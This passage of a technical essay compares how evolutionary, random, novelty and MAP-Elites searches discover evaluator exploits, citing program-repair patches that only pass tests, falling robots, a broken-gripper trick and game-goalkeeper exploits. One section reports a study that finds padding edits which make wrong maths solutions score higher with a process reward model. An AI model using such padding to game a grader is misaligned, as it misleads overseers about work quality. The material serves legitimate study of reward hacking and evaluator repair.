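A constant rate also fits the timing poorly. If an exploit were equally likely to appear at any point in a run, both would fall in the first 40 of 200 iterations only 4% of the time. The discovery rate may have dropped because the populations lost variety as they converged on complete schedules. Crude early programs may instead be easier to turn into this exploit. With only two exploits, the early timing could also be chance.

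The papers don't report how many independent samples were exploits, but the ratios suggest that none of the 8,000 used AdaEvolve's extreme exploit. That exploit scored 21,277, so a ratio of 5.06 means the best samples scored about 4,200. A single sample with the same exploit would have raised that figure to 21,277, unless the researchers had already removed it. At AdaEvolve's rate, we would expect about two such samples, but there would still be a 12% chance of none. So the data don't show that evolution found this exploit in fewer evaluations than independent sampling would.

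### Random search in program repair

Independent sampling produces varied candidates, but none builds on another. In 2014, Qi, Mao and colleagues compared this kind of search with evolution in program repair. They built RSRepair, which makes random patches without evolving them, and tested it against GenProg, which does evolve them. RSRepair needed fewer trials to find a patch that passed the tests for 23 of 24 bugs.

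A passing patch may be a real fix rather than an exploit. Qi and colleagues, the separate team that checked GenProg's patches in 2015, also checked RSRepair's. They found a correct patch for only 2 of the 24 bugs. For 14 bugs, none of the patches they analysed gave the right output even on the original test inputs. So for 22 of the 24 bugs, the number of trials measures how long the search took to find an exploit, and for the other 2 it could be how long the search took to find either an exploit or a real fix.

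This is some of the best evidence that evolution doesn't always find exploits sooner, but these bugs gave evolution little chance to improve patches gradually. Most had only one failing test, which a patch either passed or failed, so the score didn't reward partial progress. Of the 44 RSRepair patches that did give the right outputs, 37 were equivalent to a single deletion, which a search can make in one step.

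*ARJA* (2017) reports a controlled comparison of evolutionary and random search on bugs that do need several edits. The researchers created 13 artificial bugs in a Java mathematics library by changing one, two or three statements for each. They tried to repair each bug 30 times with an evolutionary search and 30 times with a random version of the same program, allowing 2,000 evaluations per attempt. The table shows four of the bugs, and the waits include the evaluations used in failed attempts.

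| Bug | Statements changed | Evolution: successes out of 30 | Random: successes out of 30 | Evolution: average wait | Random: average wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 | 1 | 30 | 10 | 300 | 4,500 |
| F2 | 1 | 17 | 19 | 2,000 | 1,550 |
| F5 | 2 | 30 | 3 | 385 | 18,100 |
| F12 | 3 | 28 | 0 | 885 | over 20,000 |

Random search found no passing patch for any of the four bugs with three changed statements, while evolution succeeded in 18 to 28 of its 30 attempts on each. Random search did slightly better than evolution on F2, where one insertion was enough. F1 also had only one changed statement, but the smallest patches that evolution found for it averaged two edits, which may be why evolution had a large advantage there.

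Random search's three successes on F5 took only 111 evaluations on average, compared with 385 for evolution, but its other 27 attempts found nothing.

The comparison doesn't measure exploits directly, because a passing patch for one of these bugs could be a correct repair. The researchers also excluded any bug that a program like Kali could patch by removing code, and most of GenProg's and RSRepair's exploits amounted to removing code. For exploits that need only one deletion, the 2014 result is probably the better guide. For those that need several edits, evolution could be more than 20 times faster, as it was on F12, if some of the intermediate edits improve the test score.

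## Do novelty search and MAP-Elites find exploits sooner?

Novelty search and MAP-Elites probably find an exploit sooner than ordinary evolution when the steps toward it lower the score, and later when the exploit is a single edit from the starting candidates. This follows from how they choose parents, but there is little direct evidence for it. Researchers have timed how soon these methods reach a legitimate goal, but the recent studies that use them or similar methods to look for flaws measure how many kinds of flaw a search finds, not how long it takes to find the first one.

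### Novelty search

Kenneth Stanley got the idea for novelty search while using Picbreeder, a platform on which people breed images by choosing the parents. According to Lehman and colleagues, he was working from a picture of an alien face when he noticed that its eyes had moved down and looked like wheels. He soon had a good picture of a car, which he hadn't been trying to make. He and Joel Lehman turned this experience into an algorithm that ignores the objective and selects whatever behaves most differently from what came before.

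The researcher first decides how to describe behaviour in numbers. For a robot in a maze, the description might be the two coordinates of the place where it stops. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Run each new candidate and record its behaviour.
2. Find the *k* most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates.
3. Take the mean distance to those *k* behaviours as the candidate's novelty score.
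4. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty score is above a threshold.
5. Breed the next candidates from those with the highest novelty scores.

In symbols, the novelty of a candidate *x* is

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)]

where μ₁ is the nearest recorded behaviour, μ₂ the second nearest, and so on. Suppose behaviour is a single number, *k* is 2, and the search has recorded behaviours at 0, 1 and 2. A new candidate at 3 is 1 away from its nearest neighbour and 2 away from the next, so its novelty is 1.5. A new candidate at 1 has distances of 0 and 1, so its novelty is 0.5. The search prefers the candidate at 3 even if it is much worse at the task.

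In novelty search, a high score doesn't give a candidate more offspring, so an exploit can't take over the population just by scoring well. It can also disappear once its behaviour is no longer novel. To know when the search first found an exploit, a researcher would have to run the evaluator on every candidate and save the results, even though selection doesn't use them.

### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites keeps the score but restricts which candidates compete. The researcher chooses a few measures of behaviour and divides their ranges into cells. The search starts with some random candidates, then repeats a short loop, which *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) sets out in pseudocode:

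1. Pick a stored candidate at random and make a changed copy.
2. Score the copy and work out which cell its behaviour belongs to.
3. Store the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the cell's current occupant. Otherwise, discard it.

The third step, the replacement rule, lets a candidate with a terrible score survive as long as no higher-scoring candidate behaves the same way. In an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, that candidate would compete with the whole population and soon lose its place.

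### Two small examples

Suppose an exploit takes five changes in a fixed order, and one edit in ten makes the next change. The starting program scores 50. Each of the first four changes lowers the score by 10, and the fifth completes the exploit and raises the score to 100.

A search that keeps only its best program has to make all five changes in one edit, which takes 10⁵, or 100,000, evaluations on average. MAP-Elites with a cell for each number of changes does far better. It stores the program that scores 40, because that program's cell is empty. With one cell filled, it always picks the right parent, and the next change takes 10 evaluations. With two cells filled, it picks the more advanced program half the time, and the next change takes 20. The total is

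10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 50 = 150

evaluations. A novelty search that always bred from the most advanced program would need only about 50.

Now suppose that one edit in 200 turns the starting program into an exploit, and that no edit to any other program does. A search that keeps editing the starting program needs 200 evaluations on average. If MAP-Elites has already filled 100 cells, it picks the starting program only once in 100 evaluations, so it needs 20,000 on average. A new archive slows the search less, because it has few other parents to choose from. If one new cell fills every ten evaluations until 100 are full, about 23% of runs find the exploit in the first 1,000 evaluations, but the average over all runs is still about 16,000.

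The handicap disappears if the other programs are just as close to the exploit. In the cache experiment by Poudel and colleagues, almost any parent was one edit away from the exploit, so picking parents from a wide archive would not have delayed it.

### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search by evolving neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot had six sensors for nearby walls and four that showed the direction of the goal. The ordinary search scored each robot on how close to the goal it finished. Novelty search rewarded robots for finishing in new places. A third version picked parents at random. All other settings were the same, and each run was limited to 250,000 evaluations.

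Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal. In the hard maze, a robot had to pass through areas much further from the goal before reaching it, so the score led the search the wrong way.

| Selection | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average evaluations | Hard maze: runs solved | Hard maze: average evaluations when solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
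| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 | not given |
| Random | 21 of 40 | not given | 4 of 40 | not given |

Novelty search was about three times faster than the ordinary search on the medium maze. On the hard maze, it needed about 41,500 evaluations per solution, while the ordinary search needed more than three million, counting evaluations in failed runs for both. Choosing parents by score worked no better on the hard maze than choosing them at random.

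*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports a similar result from a separate set of maze runs. On a medium maze, novelty search took 19,814 evaluations and the ordinary search took 48,186. On a hard maze, novelty search took 28,493 and the ordinary search took 73,643. The ordinary search's times on the hard maze varied little, with a standard deviation of 7,542. Most of those runs may have failed and stopped at a limit of about 75,000, which would explain the small variation and mean that the true gap is larger.

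Reaching the goal of the hard maze is like finding an exploit that lies behind low-scoring steps. But the dead ends resemble exploits too, because a robot that stops behind a wall next to the goal scores well without solving the maze. The ordinary search kept returning to those dead ends, while novelty search spread its robots more evenly.

Lehman and Stanley found something similar when they evolved a two-legged robot to walk. The ordinary search rewarded distance, which a robot can gain by falling further. More than 40% of its runs ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps. Novelty search rewarded new ways of falling only until they ran out, and 80% of its runs produced a repeating gait. Its robots travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for the ordinary search.

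Sims's falling creatures were an exploit of this kind, and the score rose with each step toward it, so novelty search would have no advantage in reaching it. Novelty search might well produce a falling creature just as early, because falling is easy, but it would then look for different behaviors.

### What theorists have proved

In *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, Bossek and Sudholt (2023) analysed a simple version of MAP-Elites on strings of *n* bits, with one cell for each possible number of ones. They proved that, for any scoring function, it fills every cell in an average of at most a constant times *n*² log *n* evaluations.

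When a problem's score depends only on the number of ones, strings in the same cell therefore always have the same score, and the score has no real effect on the search. The search takes just as long to reach the string of all ones whether scores rise or fall along the way. For 100 bits, the bound in their proof is about 283,000 evaluations. The table compares this bound with the earlier averages for the (1+1) algorithm.

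| What the evaluator rewards | (1+1) algorithm | MAP-Elites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every correct bit | 1,070 | at most 283,000 |
| Every correct bit, but the last three must come together | 2.7 million | at most 283,000 |
| Only the string of all ones | 2 × 10³⁰ | at most 283,000 |

The first row reflects a real slowdown, not only a loose bound. With 100 other cells filled, MAP-Elites picks the string with 99 ones only about once in 100 evaluations, so the last correction takes about 27,000 evaluations instead of 270. The archive slows the search on the easy problem but makes it practical on the last one, where it would otherwise be impossible.

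The result depends on the cells fitting the problem. Bossek and Sudholt note that their proof fails if zero and one swap meanings in some of the bits. If the only rewarded string has 50 ones instead of 100, MAP-Elites fills that string's cell almost at once, but the cell covers about 10²⁹ strings, and nothing guides the search among them.

In *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) made a closer comparison, between MAP-Elites and an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with the same mutations and as many places in its population as MAP-Elites had cells. The only difference was that a new candidate in the ordinary algorithm competed with the worst member of the population instead of the occupant of its cell. One of their problems is set cover, in which the task is to buy the cheapest collection of sets that together contain *m* elements.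 MAP-Elites finds a collection costing at most about ln *m* + 1 times the minimum in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In some cases, the ordinary algorithm needs exponential time just to get below 2ᵐ⁺¹/*m* times the minimum. Qian and colleagues attribute the difference to stepping stones, candidates that look poor but lead to good ones in other cells.

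Stephane Doncieux and colleagues hypothesised that, in the long run, novelty search samples all behaviours about equally often. That would matter most for exploits that few encodings produce. In the earlier example of a robot on a 5 × 5 × 5 grid, fewer than one random robot in 10²⁹ has five cells or fewer. If the behaviour measure were the number of cells in the body, equal sampling of the 125 possible sizes would produce such a robot about once every 25 evaluations, but only after the search had had time to spread that far.

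The theorems and maze experiments concern the time to reach a goal the researcher wanted, so they apply to exploits only by analogy. An exploit is also a high-scoring target, but nobody knows how many real exploits can be reached only through low-scoring steps. Rewarding difference could also shorten the time to find the intended solution by at least as much as the time to find the exploit.

### Elbow walking and the broken gripper

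Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites in a simulator to collect many gaits for a six-legged robot, so that if a leg was damaged, the robot could look for a gait that still worked. The search scored gaits by speed and sorted them into cells by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that the cell for gaits in which no foot ever touched the ground would stay empty. Lehman and colleagues report that the search filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

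Lehman and colleagues class this gait as a valid solution, which seems right for Cully's purpose, since a robot with six useless feet would benefit from a way to walk without them. If the team had wanted an upright robot, the gait would be an exploit, because the evaluator checked the feet but not the elbows. The gait was possible partly because the first few tenths of a second weren't scored, which gave the robot time to turn over. Sims had instead used an unscored start to close an exploit, by letting his creatures settle before he scored them.

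An ordinary search for the fastest gait would have kept an upside-down robot only if it could compete with the upright ones. MAP-Elites could keep any robot that moved without using its feet, because the cell for that behavior was empty, and then improve its speed. It may still have taken a long time to fill that cell, which would be one of 15,625 if each of the six measures had five levels.

In the second case, researchers used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so that it couldn't open or close, and expected the arm to only push the box about clumsily. The search found a way to hit the box that forced the gripper's fingers open, and the fingers then closed around the box. This let the arm carry the box to many more places.

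Lehman and colleagues list this case under "unintended debugging", alongside exploits of simulator bugs, but it is harder to classify. The arm achieved the stated goal of moving the box to new places, but it defeated the restriction that the researchers had meant to study. The behaviour is a legitimate trick if a real gripper would also spring open, but an exploit if the fingers gave way only because of a flaw in the simulated joint.

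A search with a single target might never have kept this behaviour, because pushing would have been enough if the target was a spot on the table that the arm could reach that way. But ordinary evolution can get around a disabled part when the task requires it, as it did with Moriarty and Miikkulainen's robot arm. Lehman and colleagues give no evaluation counts for the elbow-walking robot or the gripper.

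### A search for flaws in a reward model

A process reward model is a language model that scores each step of a piece of reasoning, such as a worked answer to a maths problem. Developers use these scores to choose between answers and to train other models. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) used MAP-Elites to look for edits that make a correct solution wrong but raise its score, which are evaluator exploits in the strict sense.

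The search sorted edits into 25 cells, using five kinds of edit, such as adding a confident conclusion or inserting extra checking steps, and five sizes of each. For each maths problem, it scored five starting edits and then 40 random variations. Against Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, it found 44 exploits in 4,815 evaluations. These exploits were spread over 18 of the 107 problems and 10 of the 25 cells.

Most of the exploits worked by padding. The evaluator averaged the scores of all the steps, so harmless-looking extra steps could hide a wrong answer. If a solution has *k* steps and somebody adds *m* more, the average changes by

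*m* / (*k* + *m*) × (average score of new steps − average score of old steps)

Adding four steps that score 0.9 to four that average 0.6 therefore raises the average score from 0.6 to 0.75. This doesn't work if the evaluator uses the lowest step score instead, because extra steps can't raise a minimum. With that change, the same number of evaluations produced one exploit instead of 44. On a harder set of problems, the change helped less, reducing the count from 41 to 19, although the remaining exploits were much weaker.

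The discovery rate also depends on how big a gain counts as an exploit. Testing the problems in random order, at 45 evaluations each, would take about 270 evaluations (six problems) for each problem with an exploit of any size. For a gain above 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, it would take about 1,600 evaluations (36 problems). On another reward model, the search found 645 exploits and filled all 25 cells, but no exploit gained more than 0.005.

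Shihab and Afrin compared MAP-Elites with other searches that had the same 45 evaluations per problem. The table shows how many of the 25 cells contained an exploit. The second comparison used 54 of the problems and averaged the results of two attacks.

| Search | Main comparison | Second comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trying every cell in turn | 12 | 12 |
| Random edits | 12 | 10 |
| MAP-Elites | 10 | 10 |
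| Keeping only the highest-scoring attack | 3 | 4.5 |

MAP-Elites found more kinds of exploit than a search that pursued only the highest score, but random edits did at least as well. The search space was so small that 45 evaluations were enough to try everything, so keeping an archive, as MAP-Elites does, had little chance to help with exploits that need several steps. The result still shows that an archive isn't always better than random variety.

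Shihab and Afrin show that a nearly full archive can limit how many cells still contain serious exploits, but not how severe the worst exploit is. If engineers repair the model until no attack in 96% of the cells can gain more than some small amount ε, at most 4% of the cells can contain a worse attack, which also limits the average gain. In a simulated test with 576 cells, 2,000 evaluations covered 96% of them, but the worst remaining flaw was still 62% as severe as the worst one at the start. After 4,000 evaluations, only one cell remained uncovered, and its flaw was 15% as severe as the worst one at the start.

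A visited cell isn't necessarily safe either. The archive stores the worst attack found so far in each cell, and a worse one may exist. To limit the worst case, testers would also need to know how far any possible attack can be from one they have checked, and how fast the damage can grow with that distance. If those are *r* and *L*, the worst gain is at most

ε + *L* × *r*

Shihab and Afrin tried this with rough values from their real archive. With 20 of the 25 cells checked, the result was 0.48, higher than the largest gain they had observed (0.294). It fell to 0.02 only when every cell had been checked, and even then the 25 cells didn't represent every possible edit.

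Retraining the reward model on the exploits made new ones rarer. In a matched test on 54 problems, the same attack succeeded on eight before retraining and on two to four afterwards. Exploits from random edits were as useful for retraining as those from the archive.

### Goals that beat the same goalkeeper

Electronic Arts employs people to find unfair ways of beating the computer-controlled goalkeeper in its ice hockey game NHL 26. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, tried to automate part of this work on a development version of the game. They used reinforcement learning instead of evolution, so their study is evidence about rewarding difference in general, not MAP-Elites in particular.

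Twenty players were first trained independently with an ordinary reward for scoring goals. All 20 ended up with one of two strategies, with nine taking a snapshot from the left and eleven taking a backhand shot from the right.

Their new method trains players one after another. A player gets no reward for a shot that is the same type as an earlier player's and is taken within two metres of that player's usual position. The first ten players found ten different strategies, including the two from the ordinary runs. The researchers showed their first results to the game's developers, and six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found in sessions lasting hours.

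The first player in the sequence has no earlier strategies to avoid, so its training is the same as an ordinary run. The method therefore can't find the first strategy any sooner, but it saves time on later ones. None of the 20 ordinary runs produced a third strategy, so the chance that a given run would produce one is probably below 15%, and finding one with ordinary runs would take at least six or seven more on average.

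The gains shrank as the easy strategies ran out. In a sequence of 30 players, each of the first ten found a strategy that scored at least 10% of the time, but only three of the last eleven did. Fuchs and colleagues didn't give the two methods equal total training time. Training ten players took 14 hours in one experiment and training 30 took 48 hours in the other, while each ordinary run took 16 to 152 minutes.

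### The first exploit and the number of different ones

Suppose two searches each get 10,000 evaluations. An ordinary search finds an exploit after 100, and nearly everything it produces afterwards is a variation on it. A search that rewards difference finds its first exploit after 1,000 and has found six kinds by the end. The ordinary search finds its first exploit ten times sooner, but it finds only one kind instead of six. Counting every exploit separately would make the ordinary search look better still, because it might produce thousands of copies of the same one.

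The first exploit matters most to a researcher who wants a trustworthy result from a single run, since it can spoil the rest of the run. A tester who wants to repair an evaluator cares more about how many kinds of exploit the search finds, because fixing them one at a time means running the search again after every repair. Fuchs and colleagues set out to avoid this problem.

Neither they nor Shihab and Afrin compare how soon different methods found their first exploit. The reward-model study comes closest because its searches had equal budgets, but it reports only which cells contained exploits at the end. If Shihab and Afrin saved the order of their evaluations, they could work out when each method first found an exploit on each problem. The maze experiments and the runtime proofs compare the time taken to reach a goal rather than to find an exploit.

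### Choosing what counts as different

Both algorithms depend on the researcher's choice of behaviour measures. *Vector Quantized-Elites* says the main challenge of MAP-Elites is dividing behaviour into cells, especially when there are many measures or their range has no clear limits.

Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, so robots could drive into the empty space outside, where there was always a new place to stop. Novelty search solved this maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for the ordinary search, a difference that could easily be chance. The robots could satisfy the novelty measure without learning anything about the maze, which is much like exploiting an evaluator.

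Other changes made less difference. Novelty search still worked well when Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per run instead of once, and when they divided the maze into a coarse grid and treated all positions in a square as the same. Only the coarsest grids slowed the search. With 16 squares, it took about 117,000 evaluations, roughly three times as many as usual. The search did much worse when distance to the goal was the only behaviour measure, solving the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. That measure treats two robots equally far from the goal as identical, even if they are on opposite sides of it, so the search can miss a useful stepping stone.

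An archive likewise helps search find an exploit if its measures separate a half-built exploit from ordinary candidates that score higher. Body height would have been such a measure for Sims's creatures, although search needed little help to find that exploit. In the transaction-scheduling task that Oved and colleagues studied, an archive that measured the number of transactions placed would have kept a program that placed only 3 of 300 in its own cell from the start, whatever its score. A researcher looking at the archive would also have noticed the program quickly, and might have fixed the evaluator before the exploit did any harm.

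But a researcher who knew to measure the number of transactions would probably have made the evaluator check it. Fuchs and colleagues had this problem with their own measure, which originally recorded a strategy only when the player took a shot. Some players learned to score without shooting, so the system didn't record it.
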